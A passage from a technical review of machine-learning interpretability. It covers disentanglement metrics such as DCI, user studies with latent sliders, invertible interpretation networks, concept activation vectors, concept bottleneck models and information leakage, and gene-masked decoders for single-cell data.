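This is 1 minus the entropy of the row. It equals 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is D = Σᵢ αᵢDᵢ, where αᵢ is dimension i's share of the total importance in the table. The *completeness* score is computed the same way from the columns, with logarithms to base M, and is high when each factor depends on few dimensions. *Informativeness* is a separate measure of how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

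Here is an example with two dimensions and two factors:

| | Size | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The row for dimension 1 adds up to 1.2, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.811, which gives D₁ = 0.189. The shares for dimension 2 are 0.125 and 0.875, with an entropy of 0.544, so D₂ = 0.456. Dimension 1 has 1.2 of the total importance of 2, or 60%, and dimension 2 has the other 40%. The score is therefore

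D = 0.6 × 0.189 + 0.4 × 0.456 = 0.296.

Completeness is 0.325. Both scores are low, even though one dimension clearly has the largest share for each factor, because entropy rises steeply as soon as a share moves away from 0 or 1.

Swapping the two column headings would leave D at 0.296, because the score measures only how well the columns separate. The names come entirely from the headings. The score also covers only the factors in the table, so it could be a perfect 1 even if dimension 1 encoded both size and an unlisted factor, such as vertical position. Researchers can score separation without labels by comparing which input features each dimension affects, but this method provides no headings from which to name the dimensions.

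*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* discusses how DCI can also serve as a test of alignment if the predictors are linear regressions. A perfect score then implies that each dimension follows one factor and always rises or always falls with it. But the linear version underrates dimensions that depend on a factor nonlinearly. The paper advocates measuring the two conditions separately, by testing first whether other factors affect a dimension, and then whether larger changes in its own factor produce larger changes in the dimension. Both approaches need examples with known factor values.

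### Testing whether people can use the dimensions

Ross and colleagues wanted a test that works without known factors. In their *interactive reconstruction* task, a person sees a starting image and a target image, both produced by the decoder. Each latent dimension of the starting image has a slider, or a set of buttons if its values are discrete. The person adjusts these controls until the two images match closely enough, and can skip the question after a fixed time. Someone who understands the dimensions should be able to go straight to the right control and know how to change it.

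The team first used two datasets with known factors, dSprites and a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. For each dataset, they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a reference model whose dimensions were the true factors. All the models had five dimensions. Fifteen online workers per dataset attempted five questions on each model. Each question required 90% agreement, and workers could skip it after 30 seconds.

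| Data and model | DCI | Questions completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves, VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, the models with higher DCI scores were easier to use. But people found the dSprites VAE much harder than the curves VAE, even though the two had the same DCI score. In a small pilot study, a participant thinking aloud noticed that two of the dSprites VAE's dimensions moved the sprite diagonally and found this confusing. The curves VAE had separate dimensions for the line's slope and height, which another participant identified quickly. DCI measures how much the factors mix, but not how hard people find a particular mixture.

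Another 60 workers did a more conventional task, in which they saw one example and judged whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high, using either traversals or sample images. This task did not reliably separate the models. With sample images, workers were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder of curves but only 65% for the true factors. One reason is that the true factors include the phase of the sine wave, whose lowest and highest values look almost identical. Pilot participants also reported matching the pictures directly, without trying to work out what the dimension meant. People can therefore answer questions about a traversal without having interpreted the dimension.

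For handwritten digits, where the factors are unknown, the team gave seven models to 15 workers each and required 75% agreement. Among the five models with five or fewer continuous dimensions, people completed 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE, 51% for InfoGAN (trained without an encoder-decoder reconstruction goal), 62% for the β-TCVAE and 73% for a version of the β-TCVAE trained with digit labels. The last model, which had prior semantic knowledge built in, was thus the most usable, and all ten students in a separate think-aloud study found it easier to understand than the autoencoder.

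The comparison has weaknesses. The team excluded workers who failed every digit question, which removed far more people from the hardest model, a ten-dimensional autoencoder, than from the labelled model of the same size. This probably makes the autoencoder look better than it was. The five-dimensional autoencoder and the labelled model differed in reconstruction error by the team's strict threshold for significance, but their difference in completion missed that threshold. Eight of the ten students also said the measure of agreement sometimes conflicted with how similar the images looked to them.

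The task needs no list of factors, but people still rely heavily on concepts they already have. Students who did not understand a model tended to move one slider after another and watch the agreement figure, which they found slow. Those who could recognise rotation or thickness knew where to start.

### Factors built from item tags

Dervishaj and colleagues studied recommender systems, which suggest films, music, books or businesses based on a user's past choices. Many papers in this field link disentangled user representations to interpretability, mostly from visual inspection. The team computed DCI scores for five models on four datasets, but had to construct factors because none of the datasets came with true ones.

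For three datasets, the researchers took the 100 most popular item tags or categories and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 20 groups. Each group served as a factor, and a user counted as having it if at least half of the items they had interacted with belonged to that group. For children's books, the researchers used the "shelves" on which Goodreads users file their books, merging those with similar names by hand and dropping those without a useful meaning, such as "to-read". The resulting factors summarise what people wrote about the items, but there is no evidence that these factors are the preferences that led users to choose those items.

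The team then tried to reproduce the only earlier DCI scores they could find for such models, from a 2021 paper by Nema, Karatzoglou and Radlinski. For a β-VAE on film ratings, that paper reported a disentanglement score of 0.745, but Dervishaj and colleagues obtained 0.188. On the children's books, the scores were 0.484 and 0.105. Using other types of classifier did not close the gap, and the original code was unavailable. Some of the difference may come from how the team processed the ratings and chose the number of latent dimensions. They also name the construction of the factors as a possible cause, since it involves several thresholds and manual decisions. Any score computed against such factors depends on those decisions as well as on the model.

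Their main result is a strong correlation between disentanglement and interpretability, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95. To measure interpretability, they used LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that score how much each input contributes to a classifier's prediction. They applied these methods to the classifiers they had trained to compute DCI, each of which predicts one constructed factor from the latent dimensions. They then averaged the scores over all users to get a column of importances for each factor. Their interpretability measure is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of columns. The divergence is 0 when two factors rely on the same dimensions to the same extent and 1 when they share none.

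This measure has much in common with DCI disentanglement by construction. In the example above, the columns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of their average, (0.6, 0.4), minus the average of their entropies:

0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296.

This equals the disentanglement score of the same table. The two quantities are equal whenever there are two factors whose columns each add up to 1, because both are then the mutual information between factor and dimension. With 20 factors they can differ, but they still reach 0 and 1 in the same cases.

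The correlation could still have been weak, because DCI takes its importances from the structure of the classifiers' decision trees, whereas LIME and SHAP estimate them from predictions. On the film data, for example, the model with the lowest disentanglement had the highest LIME-based score. The correlation therefore mainly shows that different ways of measuring importance in the same label-trained classifiers tend to agree. It gives little evidence that people understand disentangled dimensions better, since the study did not ask anyone to interpret them. Ross and colleagues test this more directly, though they compare only a few models.

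### Matching dimensions to labels after training

If a model has learned separate dimensions, a small set of labelled examples might be enough to name them. *SCoCCA* (2026) does this for directions in the latent space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. It averages the representations of the images in each labelled class, such as "dog" or "cat", and measures how closely each direction points towards each average. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then pairs directions with classes to maximise the total similarity.

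Because the pairing is one-to-one, every direction receives a name, even if none fits. Suppose one direction has a similarity of 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to "cat", and another has similarities of 0.2 and 0.05. The pairing with the highest total similarity names the first direction "dog", so the second becomes "cat" with a similarity of 0.05.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains when this kind of matching can work. It covers models in which a neural network predicts concepts and logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. Such a model can give correct answers with the wrong concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut. For example, if the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a self-driving car can stop correctly every time even if its "red light" variable also responds to pedestrians.

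Matching a model's concepts to labels can repair them only if the model has identified the true concepts up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each. Suppose a model learns to recognise handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. If it has only shuffled the digits, for example by outputting 8 for every 4, a few labels reveal which output stands for which digit. If it outputs 6 for two different digits, renaming cannot separate them. Marconato and colleagues consider a model unlikely to meet the identification condition by chance. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues found that existing methods often fail to meet the theoretical conditions for identifying concepts, even with several remedies combined.

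Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume that the condition holds and ask how many labels are needed to match dimensions to concepts. Their method predicts each labelled concept from all the latent dimensions at once, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. It then chooses the one-to-one matching whose coefficients have the largest total. They prove that, if the dimensions are not too strongly correlated, the number of labelled examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of dimensions.

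They tested the method on models designed to recover causal variables from data. The table shows the share of dimensions that the linear version matched wrongly:

| Model and data | 10 labelled examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulated time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE, simulated time series | 56% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| CITRIS-VAE, images of 3D objects | 49% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
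| iVAE, images of 3D objects | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A dimension can be correctly matched to a concept and still measure it poorly. With 10,000 labelled examples, the iVAE trained on simulated time series had no matching errors, but its dimensions explained on average only 28% of the variance in their assigned concepts, compared with 77% for DMS-VAE. The "correct" matching for these simulated data came from correlations between the dimensions and the true variables, so zero error means agreement with the best available pairing.

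The labels still have to express the user's own concepts. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* estimates that, for ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts, the number of labelled examples needed is proportional to ℓ if the representation is aligned, because changing each concept once reveals its dimension. Without alignment, the number can reach 2^ℓ, or 1,024 for ten concepts. Crowd workers cannot easily supply labels that require medical expertise, and labels gathered from online sources or language models may mix several people's meanings. The paper suggests training on such general labels first, then adjusting the model with a few labels from its user. How to estimate alignment without a full set of the user's labels remains an open question.

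## Translating a representation into concepts chosen in advance

Matching latent dimensions to labels works only if the model has already separated the concepts, and most trained networks have not. They spread a concept such as colour over many activations, and each activation helps encode several concepts. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) therefore leave the network unchanged and learn an invertible translation from its activations to new coordinates, grouped by concept. A user can then change a concept and translate the result back into the original network's activations.

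### The hidden vector and the invertible map

The method works on any trained network f. Choosing a hidden layer splits f into E, which runs from the input x to that layer, and G, which runs from that layer to the output. The layer's output, flattened into a list of N numbers, is the hidden vector z = E(x). In an autoencoder, E can be the encoder, G the decoder and z the latent representation. In a classifier, z might be the input to the last layer, which computes the class scores. Only a new network, T, needs training, and it learns from hidden vectors rather than images.

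T converts z into another vector of N numbers, z̃ = T(z). Esser and colleagues divide z̃ into K + 1 blocks. Blocks 1 to K each represent one chosen concept, and block 0, the *residual*, holds everything else that varies in z. For a model of coloured handwritten digits, block 1 could represent the digit and block 2 the colour. The residual would then hold properties such as the slant of the strokes.

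T consists of layers that one can undo exactly. The main kind splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and computes

h̃₁ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂),

h̃₂ = h₂ · s₂(h̃₁) + t₂(h̃₁).

Here s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ are ordinary neural networks. To invert the layer, one subtracts t₂(h̃₁) from h̃₂ and divides by s₂(h̃₁) to get h₂, then recovers h₁ in the same way. The four small networks only run forwards, so they need not be invertible. Other layers rescale the numbers and shuffle their order, so that each number eventually influences the rest.

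An edit translates z into z̃, changes one block, applies T⁻¹ to get a new hidden vector, and passes that vector to G. Without the change, T⁻¹ returns exactly the original z, so the translation does not reduce the network's accuracy. A one-way predictor could predict the colour that z encodes, but it would not show how to alter z to get a different colour. Whether block 2 represents colour depends on the training pairs, because invertibility alone does not give a block its meaning.

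### What the pairs teach

Each training pair consists of two images that share a known concept, such as two images of the same digit in different colours. Let a and b be their translated vectors, and let F be the block for the shared concept. Esser and colleagues assume that every block of a follows a standard Gaussian distribution, independently of the other blocks. The same holds for b, except that its block F should resemble the corresponding block of a:

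b_F ~ N(σa_F, 1 − σ²).

The correlation σ is 0.9 in all their experiments, which allows for some poor pairs. Training minimises

Σₖ ‖aₖ‖² + Σₖ≠F ‖bₖ‖² + ‖b_F − σa_F‖² / (1 − σ²) − log |T′(zᵃ)| − log |T′(zᵇ)|.

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the pair without the constants. The paper also omits the factor of ½ that a strict derivation puts before each squared term. The quantity |T′| measures how much T stretches volumes near a hidden vector. Without the last two terms, T could minimise the loss by shrinking every vector to zero.

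Suppose block F holds a single number. If its value for the first image is 2, its expected value for the second is 1.8. A value of 1.7 for the second image adds 0.05 to the loss, but a value of −1 adds 41. In any other block, a value of −1 adds 1, whatever the first image's value. T therefore lowers the loss by moving what the two images have in common into block F and keeping it out of the other blocks.

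The weakly supervised method of Locatello and colleagues also learns from pairs, but it has to estimate which dimensions the two images share. Here every pair is labeled with the number of its concept, so each block has a name before training. The individual values inside a block are still arbitrary, because rotating block F in the same way for both images leaves all the distances and lengths in the loss unchanged.

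### How large each block should be

Some concepts take up more of the hidden vector than others. To estimate how much, Esser and colleagues compare the hidden vectors of paired images, one position at a time. If the network encodes the shared concept, the numbers at many positions will be correlated across pairs. The score s_F adds up these correlations, the residual gets the maximum possible score, and the block sizes are

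N_F = ⌊N · exp(s_F) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)⌋.

For coloured digits and a hidden vector of 64 numbers, the sizes depended on the network's task:

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The classifier does not need colour to recognise digits, so its colour block is smaller. The formula as printed cannot produce these sizes, because a residual score of 64 would be far larger than the others after exponentiation. The sizes do fit if each score is the average correlation instead of the sum. On that reading, a concept with zero correlation would still get about 11 of the classifier's 64 dimensions, so a colour block is not evidence that the classifier encodes colour.

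### Two sketches, or no examples

Collecting pairs for every concept takes work, so a user can instead draw two sketches that differ in the concept. For "roundness", one sketch has mostly round curves and the other mostly angular ones. A style-transfer network, which redraws one picture in the style of another, then applies both styles to every training image. The resulting pairs differ only in roundness, so the loss instead encourages all blocks except F to agree.

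The two sketches replace thousands of labels, but the method still relies on what the style-transfer network learned when Esser and colleagues trained it on animal faces and a collection of paintings. The approach also suits only concepts that a change of style can express, which rules out digit identity, for example, because redrawing a 3 with rounder lines does not turn it into a 5.

The unsupervised variant uses no pairs. It trains T so that the translated vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes their dimensions independent. Rotating the axes doesn't change this distribution, so the user has to find meaningful directions after training. One way is to translate some images with an attribute and some without it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Training needs no concepts, but finding a "smile" direction this way requires faces labeled as smiling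 or not smiling.

### Swapped blocks and random walks

Esser and colleagues tested the supervised version by combining blocks from different images. For animal faces, they took the animal-type block from one image and the residual from another. The decoded picture showed the first animal's type with the second animal's direction of gaze. For fashion photographs, they transferred a person's appearance to someone in a different pose. For coloured digits, they swapped digit and colour separately. They present example pictures as evidence but do not report how often the swaps failed.

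The method can show which concepts affect a classifier's decision. The team took a digit classifier with about 97% accuracy, let one block drift randomly while holding the others fixed, and passed the results through the rest of the network. Changes to the digit block strongly affected the predicted digit, but changes to the colour block hardly did. They also examined a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that classified animals from 2,048 hidden numbers. Its predictions often changed with roundness but not with greyscale value, which suggests that it relies partly on the shape of contours.

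The unsupervised variant also turns an autoencoder into an image generator, which draws a random Gaussian vector, applies T⁻¹ and decodes the result. On four datasets, the generated images scored better than those of five competing models on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. On celebrity faces, the score was 20.2, against 30.3 for the best competitor. These scores show that T fits the distribution of hidden vectors well, but not whether any direction has a meaning.

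Later work applied invertible maps of this kind to pretrained image generators. *PluGeN* (2021) gives each labelled attribute a single dimension with an independent distribution, and can produce rare or unseen combinations of attributes. *Semantic Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2022) uses supervision to separate facial attributes in StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. Both leave the original generator unchanged.

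### Labelling units, finding directions and building bottlenecks

Network Dissection looks for concepts along a network's existing axes, which are its individual units. In an image-recognition network, each unit produces a map of where it responds in the image. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, mark the regions where a unit's response is in its top 0.5% and compare them with regions people have labelled. Their dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The score for a unit and a concept is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas added up over all relevant images. A unit is named after its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, "dog"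 covers 1,500 and 100 pixels overlap, the score is 100/2,400 = 0.042, and the unit can count as a dog detector even though 90% of the pixels it marks are outside the regions labelled "dog".

In a test on the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, human raters endorsed 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. Randomly rotating the 256 units of such a layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information and supported nearly the same accuracy after retraining (51.7% against 51.9%). The network's original axes were therefore far more interpretable than random ones.

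A concept activation vector represents a concept as a direction in a network's hidden space, so the concept does not need its own unit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their hidden vectors. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they compute how fast the zebra score h rises when the hidden vector moves in that direction, ∇h · v. The final score is the share of zebra images for which this value is positive. Any set of images yields a direction, even if it is meaningless, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores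 differ significantly from 0.5. For some concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts during training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a layer with one unit per concept and train each unit to predict that concept's label. The second part of the network predicts the target from these units alone. For knee x-rays, the model predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who thinks the model is wrong about a bone spur can overwrite that unit and see how the grade changes. Training can be *independent*, where the second part learns from the true concept labels, *sequential*, where it learns from the predictions of a finished first part, or *joint*, where both parts learn together.

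On the x-rays, the joint model was slightly more accurate than an unrestricted network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441. In a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted network and 24.0% for the independent model. The joint model's concept predictions were wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for linear predictors of the same concepts applied to the unrestricted network. Looking for directions after training can therefore miss concepts that a network could have learned to represent well.

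The bird labels show how much a dataset's preparation can shape a concept. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues set the labels for each species by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, whatever its photograph showed.

### Naming a driving model's dimensions with a segmenter

Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, automate the person who looks at a latent traversal. Their VAE encodes a road image in 32 latent dimensions, from which a small control network computes a steering command. For each dimension j, their *automatic latent perturbation assistant* does the following:

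1. It decodes the representation twice, with dimension j raised and lowered by 2σⱼ, where σⱼ is the encoder's standard deviation for that image.
2. It subtracts the second picture from the first and keeps the pixels with the highest 10% of values.
3. It groups the remaining pixels into connected regions.
4. DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that assigns a class to every pixel, determines the most common class in each region.
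5. The class that wins the most regions becomes the name of the dimension.

In the examples, different dimensions responded to features such as road edges and the outlines of vehicles. The team also measured each dimension's effect on steering by averaging the three absolute differences between the commands for the raised, lowered and original representations. These impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 for the images with the largest steering errors, and stayed below 0.5 for those with the smallest. The interpretable design was less accurate, with an average test error of 4.67, compared with 3.22 for a similar model that used a conventional image-recognition network instead of the VAE.

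The naming procedure has several weaknesses. Some pixels always fall in the top 10%, so even a dimension that the decoder ignores can receive a name. Subtracting in one direction discards the pixels that become darker. In a VAE, a dimension that carries precise information has a small σ, so a change of 2σ may cover only a fraction of its range. A segmentation class shows where the image changes but not how, so "road" does not distinguish a road that bends from one that gets wider. Bairouk and colleagues did not check the names against human judgements.

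### The knowledge each method needs

| Method | Concept list | Labelled examples | Pairs | Segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible network with pairs | One concept per block | None beyond the pairs | For every concept | No |
| Invertible network with sketches | One concept per two sketches | None | Made by a style-transfer network | No |
| Unsupervised invertible network | None during training | With and without an attribute, to find its direction afterwards | No | No |
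| Network Dissection | 1,197 visual concepts | Regions that people marked in images | No | No |
| Concept activation vectors | Any concept, one at a time | As few as 30 images, plus random images | No | No |
| Concept bottleneck model | Fixed before training | Every concept for every training example or class | No | No |
| Perturbation assistant | The segmenter's classes | None | No | Pretrained |

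The columns overlap. For example, if every image has a species label, one can automatically pair images of the same species, and a segmenter learns its classes from images that people labelled earlier. In biology, annotated sets of genes can serve as the concept list.

### Concepts missing from the list

Any method with a list, like Network Dissection, can overlook a concept that is not on it. In a bottleneck model, a missing concept also reduces accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". A list C is complete for a target Y if the input X provides almost no further information about Y once the concepts are known:

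I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

where I is mutual information. Real lists rarely meet this condition. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, an independent bottleneck model identified just 47.6% of the species correctly.

The invertible network's residual block, block 0, is one solution to an incomplete concept list. It holds anything the user did not list and still passes it to the rest of the network, so accuracy does not suffer. Bottleneck models can add unlabelled units beside the concept units for the same purpose. With 500 such units, the bird model's accuracy rose to 73.3%. But the second part of the model can then use the unlabelled units to make predictions without relying on the concepts. In the usual form of training with an incomplete list, when the residual was large, users' corrections to the concepts barely changed the model's predictions.

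Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalises the model for predicting the wrong species when all the concept units are set to their true values. This encourages the model to use the information in the concept units. With this loss, corrections improved accuracy again, and the concept predictions were about as good as those of the independent model (93.7% against 93.9% on a measure where 50% is chance). On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species were also in the independent model's top five. This overlap was 4.5 between two independent models with different random seeds, and only 2.0 for a model without the additional loss.

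The overlap shows that the two models use the listed concepts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about the 500 unlabelled units, whose small individual weights could add up to a large effect. The gain of almost 26 percentage points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, which leaves that part of each decision unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this limit but argues that a model without the residual explains no more and is much less accurate.

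A different response is to use a language model to make the list longer. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe such systems in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* A language model proposes features that help to recognise each class, and a vision-language model labels the images. Some systems label them by using CLIP to measure how similar an image is to a written description, and others use a detector, Grounding DINO, to find the feature in the image. Some proposed features are irrelevant or not visible in an image, and these can remain after filtering and influence the resulting model's decisions.

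Debole and colleagues examined the labels separately from the lists by giving three of these systems the concept lists from existing expert annotations. On three datasets, the automatic labels could still differ considerably from the experts' labels. Models often predicted the target correctly from poor concepts, so high task accuracy was not good evidence that the concepts were right. Models newer than CLIP (2021) and Grounding DINO (2023) may label images more reliably.

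Some limits would remain even with better labelling. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these systems need concepts that can be put into words, and a pretrained model that recognises them even in specialised fields. In published comparisons, they also tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which suggests that the generated lists are still incomplete. The user no longer has to write the list, but the concepts still come from the two models' training, not from the data.

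### Concepts that occur together

Esser and colleagues computed a "beard" direction in their unsupervised representation by taking the difference between the average bearded and the average beardless face. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards appear almost only on men, so the direction also reflected gender. When they moved four faces along it, three changed gender as well.

Concept activation vectors have the same problem. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the CelebA vectors for concepts that often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache", point in similar directions. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving one unit along the first also moves the hidden vector 0.6 units along the second. The team therefore learns all the vectors together, with a penalty for any pair that is not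 at right angles:

‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each row of C is one concept vector, so CCᵀ contains all the pairwise similarities, and the penalty is zero if CCᵀ equals the identity matrix I. A weight α balances this penalty against the original goal of finding the right direction for each concept.

The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and on average they separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. The vector for "pale skin" got better at this, and the one for "young" got worse. With a very large α, the vectors were much less related to the concepts. In an image generator, the original "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses to some faces. The new one added a necktie and changed the rest of the image much less.

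In a controlled test, the team printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people but only 0.5% of the others, and added white boxes that often appeared together with the timestamp. A classifier learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Removing the timestamp direction with the original vector helped a little on images with timestamps but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images, because the vector also contained other concepts. With the orthogonal vector, the classifier did well on both.

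Orthogonal concept vectors are not always appropriate, however. Kim and colleagues regard overlapping vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, as natural and useful. They compare such concepts directly by training a classifier to separate one from the other. Values along orthogonal directions can also remain statistically dependent. For the earlier Gaussian latents with variances of 4 and ¼, the axes at 45 degrees are orthogonal, yet the values along them have a correlation of −0.88. The penalty allows editing one concept without moving along another's vector, but it cannot recover the direction "necktie" would have had in a dataset where women wore neckties as often as men.

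### Extra information in a concept dimension

A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Suppose there are four equally common bird species, A, B, C and D, and only A and B have black wings. The true label for "black wings" provides 1 bit of information about the species. But if the unit outputs 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, its output identifies the species and so provides 2 bits. Thresholding the output at 0.5 gives the correct label every time, but the rest of the network can still use the exact value to tell A from B.

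This is called *leakage*. If Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of concept i and Cᵢ the true label, Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms:

- *task leakage*, I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where the representation carries more information about the target than the concept does;
- *inter-concept leakage*, I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where it carries more information about another concept than the two concepts share.

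In the example, the task leakage is 1 bit. Leakage can arise because training rewards a unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. The title of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) alludes to this gap. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) was an early report of the problem. It traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

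Measuring leakage is difficult when a concept's representation consists of many continuous numbers. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage with trained classifiers and find that the result depends on the type of classifier. Their tests rely mainly on synthetic data. Debole and colleagues use a more practical measure. They predict the target from the few concepts least correlated with it, once using the true concept labels and once using the model's outputs. These concepts should predict the target poorly, so better predictions from the model's outputs than from the true labels indicate leakage.

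*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of concept model that learned from automatically discovered concepts:

| Model | Leakage about the target | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

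The two models that leak most represent each concept with a list of numbers or a distribution, which leaves more room for other information. ECBM has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the target from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that a model bases its predictions on the concepts it displays. The figures come from a single random seed, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

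In the example with four species, rounding each output to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage. Independent training also largely prevents it, because the second part of the model is trained on true labels and can't learn to use the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. But this lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as with the independent model that identified 47.6% of the birds.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. In this account, leakage is *benign* if the representation both keeps the information about the target that the concepts lack and stores each concept's own information in the part that a user overwrites when correcting that concept. Critics had argued that leakage would make the effects of corrections unpredictable, but the experiments with the additional loss show that this need not happen. Leaked information could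 also let a model exploit accidental patterns in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but not specific to concept models, and does not test it.

Where the additional information is stored affects how easily someone can interpret a single dimension. The name "black wings" remains accurate for the concept unit if the information is in a separate residual. If it is mixed into the unit's own value, as in the example, a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 looks like slightly less confidence about the wings when it actually means a different species.

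## Decoders that tie each dimension to few features, by annotation or by learning

A decoder normally lets every latent dimension influence every input feature. Some models remove most of these connections with a *mask*, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each feature and a column for each latent dimension. A zero prevents that dimension from influencing that feature. The zeros and ones can come from an annotation, such as a database of the genes involved in each biological process, which builds a list of known concepts into the decoder. The model can also learn them from unlabelled data.

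### Why a short column is readable

Many of these models describe single cells. Sequencing counts the RNA molecules that each gene has produced in a cell, which gives a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. A mask for four human genes might look like this:

| Gene | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ISG15 | 1 | 0 |
| IFIT1 | 1 | 0 |
| CDK1 | 0 | 1 |
| CCNB1 | 0 | 1 |

With a linear decoder, the predicted expression of gene j is

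x̂ⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖ Wⱼₖ zₖ,

where M is the mask and W holds the weights that training adjusts. If ISG15 has a weight of 0.8 on dimension 1, raising z₁ by 1 raises its predicted expression by 0.8 in every cell and leaves CDK1 unchanged. The column of weights therefore describes the dimension's effect completely, whereas a latent traversal describes it only around one input.

A biologist can name these dimensions from the genes. ISG15 and IFIT1 respond to interferon, a signal that cells release during viral infections, while CDK1 and CCNB1 drive cell division. The mask makes naming easier because the biologist only has to work out what a few familiar features have in common. This works because the features already have names and meanings, whereas a list of 40 pixel positions would help much less.

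A linear decoder without a mask gives every gene a weight on every dimension. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, fitted such a model, LDVAE, with 20 dimensions to 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. They interpreted each dimension by looking at the genes with the largest weights. One dimension had large weights for Pou5f1 and Tdgf1, which matter for an early embryonic tissue, and another had large weights for the haemoglobin genes of developing red blood cells. The linear decoder reconstructed the data less accurately than an ordinary VAE, and the reader still had to decide how many genes to count as important for each dimension.

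### Masks copied from gene annotations

*VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity* (Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues, 2021) takes the mask from gene databases. VEGA is a VAE with a nonlinear encoder, one latent dimension per gene set, and a single masked linear layer as its decoder. The model for immune cells used 674 gene sets from Reactome, a database of biological pathways.

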